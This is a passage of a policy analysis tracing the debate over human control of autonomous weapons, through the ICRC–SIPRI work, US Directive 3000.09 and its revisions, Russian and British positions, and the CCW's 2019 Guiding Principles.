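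The connection weakens with time, which the report illustrates by contrasting a ten-minute flight with two days of loitering, during which far more can change. But the ICRC thought the type of target was perhaps the most important factor, because the loss of agency and dignity is most acute when a weapon targets people directly. It suggested that these concerns might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons altogether.

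In November 2018, the ICRC submitted a working paper called *The Element of Human Control* to the CCW's annual meeting. Its news release, *Autonomous weapons*, urged states to determine the type and degree of control "necessary" to comply with humanitarian law and satisfy ethical concerns. Switzerland had complained in 2015 that words like "meaningful" have no meaning until delegations connect them to a goal. "Necessary" was more useful than the other adjectives because the ICRC connected it to two goals. In March 2019, the ICRC described the working paper's approach as "human-centred" and said it should guide states in developing limits on autonomy.

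The ICRC seems to have considered the choice of adjective secondary. This let it talk to governments that disliked Article 36's phrase without adopting the American one itself.

### The study with SIPRI

The ICRC then worked with SIPRI on what control would involve in practice. The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the project. Moyes of Article 36, Asaro of ICRAC and Dahlmann of iPRAW attended its workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where participants tested ideas on fictional but realistic scenarios at sea, on land and in the air.

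According to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), the difficulty is that the law requires judgments about changing circumstances, while a weapon works only with measurements. If a weapon also uses machine learning to change how it selects targets during an operation, its user may not be able to foresee what it will do.

Workshop participants disagreed about whether engineers could ever solve these problems. Some thought that more sophisticated weapons would need less human control. Others thought the law requires human judgment however good the technology becomes. Both sides accepted three kinds of control as a minimum for the time being:

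1. **Control over the weapon's parameters.** People limit the type of target, the time and area in which the weapon operates, and its destructive effects. They can also build in a fail-safe, such as self-destruction if the weapon leaves its area.
2. **Control over the environment.** People use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones.
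3. **Control through human–machine interaction.** People supervise the weapon while it operates and can override it or switch it off.

This agreement is useful but somewhat fragile. Those who trust future technology think the measures address today's limitations and could lapse when engineers overcome them. They might accept the measures as current good practice but object to a treaty that made them permanent.

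Boulanin and colleagues expected armed forces to need all three kinds of control in most situations, in different proportions. A human supervisor is too slow to protect a ship facing many missiles at once, so the ship's weapon needs a narrow target profile and clear surroundings. If an enemy may jam the radio link and cut off supervision during an attack, the weapon needs tighter limits and a fail-safe from the start. Weapons aimed at people are the hardest case. A soldier can surrender or be wounded in a moment, which makes attacking them unlawful, and neither a target profile nor a fence around the area reliably prevents such an attack. The researchers therefore expected these weapons to need more human supervision, or even direct remote control, which would mean they were no longer autonomous.

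Supervision is expensive, however. The study quotes a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of humans, *N*<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry. The extra person is a safety officer, so two drones with one payload each would need five people. Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because an army can use more of them with fewer people, so a serious supervision requirement would remove part of the reason for buying them.

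A human in the loop may also add little control. Boulanin and colleagues warned that if a machine proposes targets and a person rubber-stamps them, the system could be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one. Article 36 had raised the same concern with its example of the fire button.

Boulanin and colleagues used human control as the study's framework, partly because many states had accepted the idea and partly because it does not depend on any particular technology. But they thought it difficult, "and perhaps counterproductive", to put detailed technical criteria for human control into rules. They suggested that states instead write new rules as limits on certain weapons and on how people use them, along with requirements for supervision. They left open whether the rules should be binding.

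### The 2021 recommendations

The ICRC settled that question on 12 May 2021, when its president, Peter Maurer, called for new binding rules in a speech to diplomats. It feared that armed forces would otherwise use autonomous weapons over wider areas, for longer, in cities and against people. The ICRC (2021) wanted the new rules to clarify existing law and add to it where ethical concerns went beyond what the law covered.

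The ICRC recommended two prohibitions, along with restrictions on all other autonomous weapons. The recommendations closely follow the SIPRI study, which ICRC adviser Neil Davison co-wrote. He had also prepared the ethics report.

| In the 2020 study | In the 2021 recommendations |
|---|---|
| The user must have reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects | Prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
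| Limits on the type of target | Prohibit weapons designed or used against people; restrict the rest, for instance to objects that are military by nature |
| Limits on time, area and effects | Limit duration, geographical scope and scale of use |
| Control over the environment | Limit situations of use, for instance to those without civilians or civilian objects |
| Human–machine interaction | Require effective supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation |

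An object is military "by nature" if its character makes it a military objective, as with a warship or an incoming missile. A bridge, by contrast, can become a lawful target because an army uses it and can later stop being one, so it is a poor target for a weapon that selects targets by shape or heat.

The ban on targeting people goes beyond the study, which had recommended closer supervision in such cases. The ICRC based the ban on ethics and on the need to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it would have required armies to give up little at the time, because the ICRC knew of no autonomous weapons in use against people except landmines. Most of the restrictions also matched existing practice. Armies usually switched their systems to autonomous mode only briefly, kept many of them fixed in place, and supervised almost all of them.

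Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* praised both the call for new law and the structure of the recommendations. Campaigners had already proposed a treaty with similar rules.

### A definition of control or a substitute for it?

The ICRC's recommendations do not use the word "meaningful", and they use "effective" only to describe supervision. The ICRC referred to human control to explain its proposed rules but did not make it a rule in itself. It said autonomous weapons put "human control and judgement" at risk, and it gave "human judgement and control in relation to a specific attack" as one purpose of the limits on duration, area and scale.

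With rules like these, two governments could disagree about what meaningful control is and still agree that a weapon may target only warships, for at most an hour, in an area closed to civilian shipping. An outsider could check at least some of these limits. France and India had called the concept of meaningful control vague, and such rules would largely meet France's objection.

But the ICRC did not propose an hour or any other figure, and states would need a standard for choosing one. The obvious standard is how long a commander's judgment about an attack remains valid, a question Article 36 also raised about the sensor-fused shell. States would still have to negotiate over human control even if the rules didn't mention it. The words "sufficiently", "effective" and "timely" are also open to interpretation. Scharre expected the argument to move to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable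 autonomous weapon" if the recommendations gained support.

The rules and the concept also cover different cases. Suppose a sentry gun selects and fires at people by itself in a sealed area with no civilians, and an attentive operator can stop every shot. Some people would say the operator has meaningful control, but the ICRC would still ban the gun. In the opposite case, software lists targets and an exhausted officer approves each one within seconds. Because a person formally chose every target, a government could argue that this is not an autonomous weapon and that the ICRC's rules do not apply. Article 36's duty of control would still cover the officer because it applies to every attack, whatever the weapon.

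The recommendations therefore specify much of what control requires for autonomous weapons, so states may not need the phrase in a treaty on those weapons. They don't replace a general duty of human control, particularly if software increasingly advises people on targets without firing itself.

### The 2023 appeal and the latest position

On 5 October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly appealed to states to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026, a deadline the CCW missed. They asked for prohibitions and restrictions much like those the ICRC had proposed in 2021, and the appeal added the UN's political authority to these proposals. They also called on states to preserve human control over the use of force, again without an adjective such as "meaningful".

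In its October 2025 position paper, updated in March 2026, the ICRC kept the two prohibitions and the restrictions but argued for them mainly from existing law, leaving ethics and accountability outside the paper's scope. Its case against targeting people now rests largely on how quickly a person's legal protection can change before a strike. The ICRC also argues that some weapons whose functioning changes after activation may already be unlawful, because users who cannot understand or predict them cannot limit their effects. It still refers to a "loss of human control" and calls for "context-specific human judgement" and "effective" supervision.

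An addition to the rules would allow a weapon, where necessary, to destroy or neutralise itself as an alternative to human intervention. This makes the rules fit existing weapons better. For example, they could accommodate a sensor-fused shell, which nobody can call back but which neutralises itself if it finds no target.

The more of its rules the ICRC derives from existing law, the more easily a state such as Russia can answer that no new treaty is necessary. The ICRC replies that general rules do not make clear enough to developers and users which weapons they must avoid, and that without agreed limits, practice may erode the protection the law now gives. It already sees a trend towards looser limits on where, and against what, armed forces may use these weapons. If that trend continues, the ICRC will no longer be able to tell governments that most of its proposed restrictions only describe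 what their armies already do.

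## American and Russian resistance to the phrase

The United States and Russia have both argued against making "meaningful human control" an international standard, but for different reasons. American officials object to the word "control" and have their own wording. Russia has been willing to discuss control as long as each state decides for itself what it involves. Britain, by comparison, promised human control early, but for years it defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that the promise ruled out almost nothing.

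### The 2012 directive

The American formula is slightly older than the campaigners' phrase. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012. Article 36's first paper on meaningful human control came five months later, so the directive can't have been a reply to it. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted it, according to the introduction to his commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He later co-wrote the CNAS primer on meaningful human control, which helps explain why the primer's points on testing and training are so close to the Pentagon's.

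The policy does not define what level of judgment is "appropriate", but it does set more concrete requirements. Tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. A weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the time its commander intended must break off or get further input from the operator. Operators must have a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must do so with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war.

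The directive also requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some categories are exempt, including guns like the Phalanx, which may select and engage targets under human supervision to defend a crewed ship or a base. That exemption doesn't cover weapons that select people as targets. The directive doesn't prohibit those weapons, but they need approval from the three officials. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive the requirements for senior approval, except the legal review.

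Speaking for the American delegation in Geneva, Meier (2015) told other states in *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* that the directive "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons. He also said that its additional requirements were meant to "ensure" appropriate levels of human judgment. That is somewhat stronger than the policy's central sentence, which requires only a design that *allows* people to exercise judgment, whether or not they do.

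### Judgment instead of control

Meier did not criticize the word "control" in that statement, although American delegates had complained in 2014 that the campaigners' phrase left out much of what people do when they develop and use a weapon. The United States expanded on this argument in working papers for the expert group in 2018 and 2019.

The United States was concerned that people might read "control" too narrowly, as if someone had to steer the weapon or approve each shot by hand. Human judgment also enters at many other points, such as when engineers design the weapon, testers decide whether it is reliable enough, and commanders choose it for a mission. The United States cared mainly about whether the weapon did what these people intended, which a machine may sometimes do more accurately than a person at the controls. It also defended "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible word,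 since the right amount of human involvement varies with the weapon and the situation.

In an August 2018 paper, the United States added that an operator can control a weapon without exercising judgment. Someone who approves every strike by reflex has full control of the weapon but exercises hardly any judgment. Article 36 had used nearly the same example, its fire button, to conclude that control must be meaningful, but the United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for.

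The claim about accuracy is convincing when it concerns guidance. A bomb that corrects its own course gives its crew less manual control than one that simply falls, but it is more likely to hit the bridge they chose. If a weapon also selects the target, though, the commander may have given only a description, such as "radars of this type in this area", and the weapon may hit something that fits it in a place the commander would never have agreed to strike. Noel Sharkey of ICRAC told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in 2023 that some loitering weapons home in on radar on the assumption that it belongs to an air defence battery, but that the radar could be on a hospital roof.

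His example also illustrates critics' objection to the American standard, that judgment at the design stage could satisfy the directive's central sentence without anyone assessing a particular attack. Engineers might test such a weapon for years, three officials might approve it, and a commander might send 40 of them to search a region. Many people would have exercised judgment, as the design allowed, but nobody may have looked at where any particular radar stood.

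The United States can fairly answer that the directive separately requires commanders to follow the law of war, which includes taking precautions in attack. The critics have shown that the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not prevent the 40 launches, but not that American policy would permit them. Whether the law of war would prevent them depends largely on whether they count as one attack or 40, which lawyers also dispute.

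The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch defend "control" by arguing that it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. This seems right, because a supervisor may recognise an unlawful strike but have no means of stopping it. The American example of the reflexive operator shows that control without judgment is inadequate, but not that judgment alone is enough. The ICRC's wording, "human judgement and control", includes both.

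Some American military lawyers have thought the two standards much closer than the diplomacy suggests. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), an Air Force lieutenant colonel writing in a personal capacity, argued that the Pentagon's rules on displays, deactivation and senior approval seemed to require meaningful human control "in all but name". He also thought that autonomous weapons differed enough from earlier ones to need an additional legal standard, and was willing to call it meaningful human control. But he considered the phrase "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone explained what it required in practice.

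Cook proposed that lawyers reviewing a weapon should consider time, geography and discernment. Time is the longest period that could pass between a person's last chance to abort or divert the attack and the weapon's strike. Geography includes the size of the area and what is in it, so a large stretch of open sea may be better than a few city blocks. Discernment is the weapon's ability to tell what it is about to hit, along with any requirement that it do so before striking. Reviewers would weigh all three together, and a weapon that did badly on one would have to do well on the others.

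The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, does well under this test. The pilot loses control of it at launch, but it flies for only a few minutes, within roughly 100 kilometres and high above the ground, toward a target that the crew has designated. An anti-personnel mine does very badly, because it can remain active for decades and can't distinguish a soldier from a child or an animal. Cook also mentioned a planned unmanned vessel that falls between the two and could reportedly hunt submarines for up to 90 days without human contact. That length of time would count against it, though operating in the open sea might partly make up for that.

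Cook's test gives "appropriate" some of the content the directive leaves out, and it uses much the same limits Article 36 had drawn from its sensor-fused shell. However, he meant it for the legal reviews held before development and deployment. A weapon could pass because reviewers expected armed forces to use it at sea, and a commander could later send it over a town. Article 36's demand for control over each attack addresses the commander's decision.

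### The 2023 revision

The Pentagon replaced the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the CNAS primer, was by then a Pentagon official and explained the changes to reporters. He said the new text "doesn't change the approval requirements" and that a new working group would collect the information senior officials needed for their decisions (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically, but considered it an inadequate response to the risks.

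The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the earlier sentence on human judgment, changing only "shall" to "will", but tightens some of the surrounding requirements. A weapon must now keep an engagement within the geographic area its commander intended, as well as the intended time frame. This brings the policy closer to what Article 36 and the ICRC had asked for, although the Pentagon set no maximum for either the area or the time. Designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can examine and explain.

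The exemptions from senior review became wider. In 2012, the exemption for supervised defensive weapons covered bases and vehicles with people in or on them. The 2023 version adds weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. A supervised gun may protect an empty drone boat without the extra approvals, provided it fires at objects and not at people. The usual reason for automating defence, saving a crew with seconds to live, does not apply to an empty boat.

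Critics paid particular attention to the deletion of references to a possible "loss of control" of a weapon. The 2012 version included several, but the corresponding policy paragraphs of the 2023 version refer instead to failures and to interference by unauthorised parties. The Harvard clinic called the deletion problematic and noted that the United States had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in multilateral meetings.

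The practical effect was probably small. In its main policy paragraphs, the 2012 directive used "loss of control" to mean losing a weapon to unauthorised parties, such as hackers, and the new version still requires protection against them. But the supporting sections also referred to "loss of control of the system" without mentioning such parties. It would have been awkward for American diplomats to call control the wrong measure while their defence department listed its loss as a danger.

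### American wording abroad

In February 2023, the United States presented its preferred language to other governments at a conference in The Hague, in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The original text asked states to ensure that military personnel exercised appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment. More than 50 states have endorsed the revised version of November 2023. The declaration covers military AI in general and is not legally binding. The campaigners wanted a treaty because it would legally bind governments. A voluntary declaration allowed the United States to settle the wording with willing partners, without the consent of every CCW state.

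NATO had already adopted similar language. Its 2021 principles for the use of AI in defence call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The Pentagon had used the same words in its AI principles the year before. American wording has therefore spread as well, mostly through non-binding commitments among allies. Both sets of principles drop the word "human" before "judgment".

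### A directive under revision, 2026

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive again, and ordered a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. A standard that officials may rewrite every year is easier to adapt to new technology, but other governments can rely on it less.

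The memorandum does not mention human judgment, but it requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed. It also requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. The American government evidently accepts the word "control" when it means the state's control over its own technology, but objects to an international duty that would let others judge whether a commander had enough control.

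Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, feared that the update would weaken the existing standard. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise human judgment. His concerns were largely military. He warned that a hastily fielded weapon might hit American troops, and that an enemy might trick such a weapon into harming civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to the United States.

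A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive covers weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention and provides a procedure for approving them, so it doesn't require a human in the loop. As Cook noted, it avoids "loop" terminology altogether. The official's assurance went further than the underlying policy, much as Lord Astor's had in 2013. In late July, Just Security said the update was still pending and that the Pentagon should use it to tighten its definitions.

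Congress, meanwhile, considered writing the standard into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that, under the draft, this means operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also forbid using these technologies for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

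"Ensure personnel exercise" is a stronger requirement than "designed to allow". If Congress adopted it, the department would have to make sure that people actually used their judgment, and designing systems to allow this would no longer be enough. The draft still doesn't tie that judgment to each attack, and the same committee urged the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. But senators from both parties accepted a text that keeps the American term while coming close to Article 36's 2016 list, with supervision, intervention and information for the operator.

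### Russia: control, but at each state's discretion

In November 2014 Russia doubted that the CCW should continue discussing autonomous weapons at all, an objection that has little to do with vocabulary. The following April, Wareham noted that Russia had for the first time affirmed the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons. Russia also said then that the human factor should grow as weapons became more autonomous. Taken literally, this would require users to do more to plan, limit and supervise a weapon's use as the weapon did more by itself.

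At the same meeting, Russia was among the states that discussed the Martens Clause, an old provision in the law of armed conflict. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners cite it as a reason for a ban, but a state can also argue that, because of the clause, the law has no gap for a new treaty to fill.

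Russia moved towards that conclusion in its working papers for the expert group. In 2017 it complained that delegations were discussing weapons that had no working examples, and warned against restricting technology that also had civilian uses. In 2019 it argued that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons might make fewer errors than human operators, a point on which it largely agreed with the United States. It still called human control an important limit on these weapons, but said states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves.

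This is a significant change, even though the word "control" remained. In 2015 Russia had addressed how much human involvement a weapon needs. By 2019 it was mainly addressing who decides, and if each state decides for itself, no other state can show that it has decided wrongly. A general could launch a group of drones with a two-day search time without supervising them further, and the government could call the launch order its chosen method of control.

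Russia's position has some merit. The law of armed conflict mostly sets the results armies must achieve, such as sparing civilians where feasible, and leaves them to organise their own command posts. Weapons also differ so much that one procedure is unlikely to suit them all. However, a court can examine whether a precaution was feasible because the law, not the accused state, sets that standard, and Russia's version of human control has no such outside standard.

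Sharkey told the Lords committee that most developers had claimed to keep humans in control ever since the campaign attracted press attention, but that Russia was different. He said the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov had openly tested a system for several years that learns to recognise targets and fires at them, and had advertised two drones used in Ukraine, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet, as carrying such systems. Sharkey was repeating the company's own account, which does not prove that Russian soldiers let these drones choose their targets. The advertising suggests that at least one Russian manufacturer saw little commercial risk in saying the drones could do so.

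### Britain: a promise with a high threshold

Britain accepted the campaigners' phrase in 2014, but made it apply to very little. It told the CCW in 2016 that it counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher level intent and direction". Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) objected that this put autonomous weapons beyond any foreseeable technology. The government could sound progressive by announcing that it had no plans to acquire them, while it developed weapons with increasing autonomy.

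The United States took nearly the opposite approach from Britain. It rejected the phrase but defined autonomous weapons broadly enough to include existing ones like the Phalanx, which the British definition left out. The American standard was weaker, but it may restrict an army more than the British one, which applied to no existing weapons. Sharkey told the Lords committee that most states had since adopted some version of the American definition.

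Members of the British parliament objected too. A House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence called for a definition "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world". In April 2018, Mark Lancaster, a defence minister, rejected calls for a change. But within weeks, the ministry published a paper on cooperation between humans and machines, with a short annex on what "autonomy" means. The annex kept the official definition, describing it as suited to ethical and legal discussions, where autonomy implies a kind of agency that no machine has. For other purposes, it suggested treating autonomy as a matter of degree and balancing what the software does against direct human control.

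Article 36 welcomed this as a subtle shift but advised Britain not to rush into a new definition of autonomous weapons. It thought Britain should instead explain what human control is necessary when armed forces identify a target and apply force at a particular place and time. It also urged Britain to support treaty negotiations, where other states could have asked for the same explanation.

Britain's later explanations have been rather general. According to The Cove, the defence ministry promises in its policy framework to ensure "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement", and a ministry publication of November 2024 uses "appropriate human oversight". Britain has kept Article 36's phrase but explains it with the words that states chose in 2016 to avoid that phrase.

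## The 2019 Guiding Principles

In November 2019 the CCW's member states adopted eleven non-binding Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons. Most governments in the talks were by then using the term "human control", but the relevant principle refers to "human-machine interaction", a phrase already used in a heading on the expert group's agenda. States needed wording that nobody would block, as they had in 2016 when they settled on "appropriate human involvement".

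### Ten "possible" principles, 2017–2018

The Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group's first session, held from 13 to 17 November 2017. In Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2017), campaigners wrote that dozens of states had affirmed the importance of "meaningful or appropriate or adequate" human control over critical functions. The three adjectives show how loose that agreement was. Acheson (2017) argued in *These are the droids we're looking for*, a report for the same organisation, that it was already time for a political or legal response. The group agreed on a report by consensus that year but drew up the principles only in 2018.

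Gill chaired two more sessions, in April and August 2018. In April he showed delegations the "sunrise slide", a diagram of the points at which people deal with a weapon. The version in the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) has six of these "touch points", numbered 0 to 5: political direction before development; research and development; testing, evaluation and certification; deployment, training, and command and control; use and abort; and assessment after use.

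Only "use and abort" concerns a particular attack. An army could exercise extensive control at the other five stages and still have no person controlling individual strikes. Some delegations argued that spreading human control over several stages does not dilute responsibility, because people are accountable at every stage. But accountability does not ensure control, since an engineer and a commander may both have to answer for a strike that neither could have foreseen or stopped.

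Gill's summary of the discussion also records stricter demands, that humans decide when and where to use force and that a weapon keep at least an intermittent link to its chain of command. Taken literally, the second demand would rule out Article 36's sensor-fused shell, which takes no orders after launch. States agreed by consensus to a weaker conclusion, that human responsibility "could extend to intervention" in a weapon's operation, but only where this was possible or feasible.

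On 30 August Gill introduced the term "human agency" into the draft conclusions, although delegations had been discussing human control. Acheson wrote in *Effectuating our intention* (2018) that the new term prolonged the talks because delegates first had to work out what it meant. The United States called meaningful human control "divisive" and preferred to talk about judgment. The next day's negotiations ran eight hours over, until 1:10 on Saturday morning, according to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that attended as an observer. Some states argued during those negotiations that the group should simply keep talking because it lacked a common understanding of human control or of the weapons themselves.

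Few delegations seem to have expected to negotiate principles at all. In *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018), Acheson described their confusion on the Friday, when they realised that governments might later use the text to limit the discussion. Two disputes that night are still visible in the wording:

- Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept any mention of the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. The agreed principle asks only for "consideration" of how the technology might help to uphold the law.
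- Austria and Costa Rica insisted on references to ethics and human rights, while the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply. The principles mention ethics and "applicable international law", but not human rights.

Austria, Brazil and Chile had also proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty "to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions" of weapons. Australia, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United States blocked it as premature. The group's report lists the proposal among the options, but without the word "meaningful".

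States ended the session with ten "possible guiding principles". None of them contained "human control" as a phrase of its own.

### The dispute over "human control" in 2019

Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia, chaired the group in 2019. Russia had refused the usual ten formal days, so he had only seven and added three days of informal meetings. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019) reports a "strong proposal" at the opening on 25 March to shorten the discussion of the human element, but ICT4Peace (2019) found that a majority that week agreed human control was necessary.

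*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's SIPRI review of the year's talks, names Australia and the United States as the main critics of the term. Both thought "control" was open to different and even contradictory interpretations. Australia described its own "system of control", meaning all the processes by which people direct a weapon from design to use. Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and Britain looked for a compromise and suggested alternatives such as human responsibility, supervision, involvement or authority, and "type and degree of human–machine interaction".

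Gjorgjinski circulated five sets of draft conclusions between May and August, listed by date in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In May he arranged his points under the ten existing principles. In June he suggested turning some of those points into new principles, as he explains in the United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). The eleventh principle probably began as one of these points.

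By mid-August the draft no longer mentioned human control. Peter Asaro complained about this on 19 August in a statement for ICRAC (2019), and reminded the chair, Gjorgjinski, that the principles were meant to guide the talks, not to be their outcome. Gjorgjinski issued a new draft that evening. According to *This cannot be kicked down the road any further* (Acheson, 2019), it recommended that the group spend part of the next two years reaching common understandings of human control.

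This made human control a topic for later meetings without committing anyone to exercise it, but Russia objected even to that. On 20 August its delegation, which had stayed away from the informal consultations, tried to remove every reference to human control, ethics and morality. Wareham noted in Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Options for the Way Forward* (2019) that more than a dozen states raised human control that day, and she objected to the "downplaying of human control" in the draft. The European Union also wanted common understandings on human control, according to a statement published by its diplomatic service, EEAS (2019).

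The last meeting ended at 3:08 a.m. on 22 August. Acheson (2019) reported in *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* that the United States, France, Russia and Britain had objected to all references to human control, particularly one in the new principle. They accepted "consideration of the human element" instead. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore "human control" and failed. The American delegation then said it was open to discussing the concept in future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they expected it to be a main subject the next year.

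Acheson wanted a treaty and wrote this angry account on the day the meeting ended. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin had no such stake, and they say the phrase was removed at American insistence alone. The American role is therefore well established, while the evidence on the other three governments comes from Acheson. Britain's role is the least clear, because Britain had also proposed compromise terms that spring.

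The French objection is surprising because in 2018 France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration that would include the necessity of human control. Earlier in 2019 the French armed forces minister had also said France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that could "escape any form of human control". The objection is consistent with these statements if France meant to rule out only weapons under no human control at all. A general requirement of control would have gone further, since other states could then have asked whether France exercised enough control.

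CCW states adopted the principles at their annual meeting of 13–15 November 2019. By then they were arguing mainly about the length of future talks and the group's mandate. Almost all states wanted 30 days of talks over the next two years, and only Russia insisted on 20. They agreed on 10 days in 2020 and 10 to 20 in 2021. Russia also opposed letting the group work on the "development" of a framework for these weapons in addition to its "clarification" and "consideration", but the final mandate included the word. The Arms Control Association reported that states could not agree to start work on a legal instrument.

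### The eleven principles

States introduced the list by affirming that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the group's work. They agreed on the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". In summary:

- (a) International humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, including any lethal autonomous ones.
- (b) Humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. This applies over a weapon's whole life cycle.
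- (c) Human-machine interaction should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law.
- (d) There must be accountability for developing, deploying and using them, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
- (e) States must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, as their legal obligations require.
- (f) States that develop or acquire these weapons should consider physical security, hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists might obtain them.
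- (g) Risk assessment and mitigation should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
- (h) States should consider using the technology to uphold compliance with the law.
- (i) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise it.
- (j) The talks and any resulting policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
- (k) The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue, since it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations.

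Only principle (c) was new in 2019. States kept the wording of the other ten, relettered eight of them, and dropped "possible" from the list's title.

Several principles restate rules or practices that nobody disputed. Richard Moyes went through the principles one by one in Article 36's *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019). He thought that (a) added nothing, because no state had claimed that humanitarian law did not apply. He saw more value in (g), which could cover harm that builds up over many attacks as well as harm from a single one. On (k), he noted that states had called the CCW an appropriate framework but not *the* appropriate forum, which left them free to negotiate elsewhere.

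### What "human-machine interaction" requires

Under principle (c), human-machine interaction "should ensure" that a weapon's potential use is lawful. This interaction "may take various forms" and may happen "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon". States should consider factors such as the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities when deciding the "quality and extent" of the interaction.

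Interaction is a much broader idea than control, and the word by itself excludes almost nothing. An engineer who writes targeting software interacts with the weapon, and so does the person in Article 36's example who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. The limit in (c) comes from the purpose of the interaction, which is compliance with the law. Pressing the button is not enough if the person cannot tell whether the attack is lawful.

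This makes (c) similar to the "compliance-based" approach that Switzerland had proposed in 2016. Principle (c) treats the human role as a means of complying with the law, so the role can shrink if another means works as well. A state that trusts its software could conclude that thorough testing is all the interaction it needs. A state that thinks the law itself requires human judgment would reject that reading, and (c) does not settle the disagreement. Article 36's duty of control would still require a person to judge each attack, however good the software was.

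Principle (c) also uses a weaker verb than the neighbouring principles. Human responsibility "must be retained" under (b) and accountability "must be ensured" under (d), but interaction only "should ensure" lawful use. Principle (c) also leaves open who must interact with the weapon, and whether that person must know what its sensors respond to, be able to stop it, or make a new decision before each attack.

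Moyes saw some value in the reference to operational context, arguing that if context matters, at least some of the interaction should happen when a person can consider it. But he noted that "operational context" could mean a particular operation or merely the fact that a weapon will be used at sea. A navy following the narrow reading would have to find out which ships are in the area before launching a weapon that searches for targets, while one following the broad reading could approve the weapon for the open ocean years in advance. Moyes concluded that (c) was a useful addition, "but only as a placeholder" for more substantial work elsewhere.

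Principle (b) is firmer about responsibility, but it concerns "decisions on the use of weapons systems", which can be far less specific than decisions on individual attacks. An officer who sends out a drone to hunt for radars for two days has made such a decision and remains responsible for it. The principle does not require the officer to look at the area again before the drone strikes, but it prevents a government from blaming the machine afterwards. Moyes thought this worth affirming, partly because some campaigners also wrote as if the law's duties fell on weapons. Saying that a robot cannot apply the rule of proportionality, for instance, wrongly implies that the law requires the robot to apply it.

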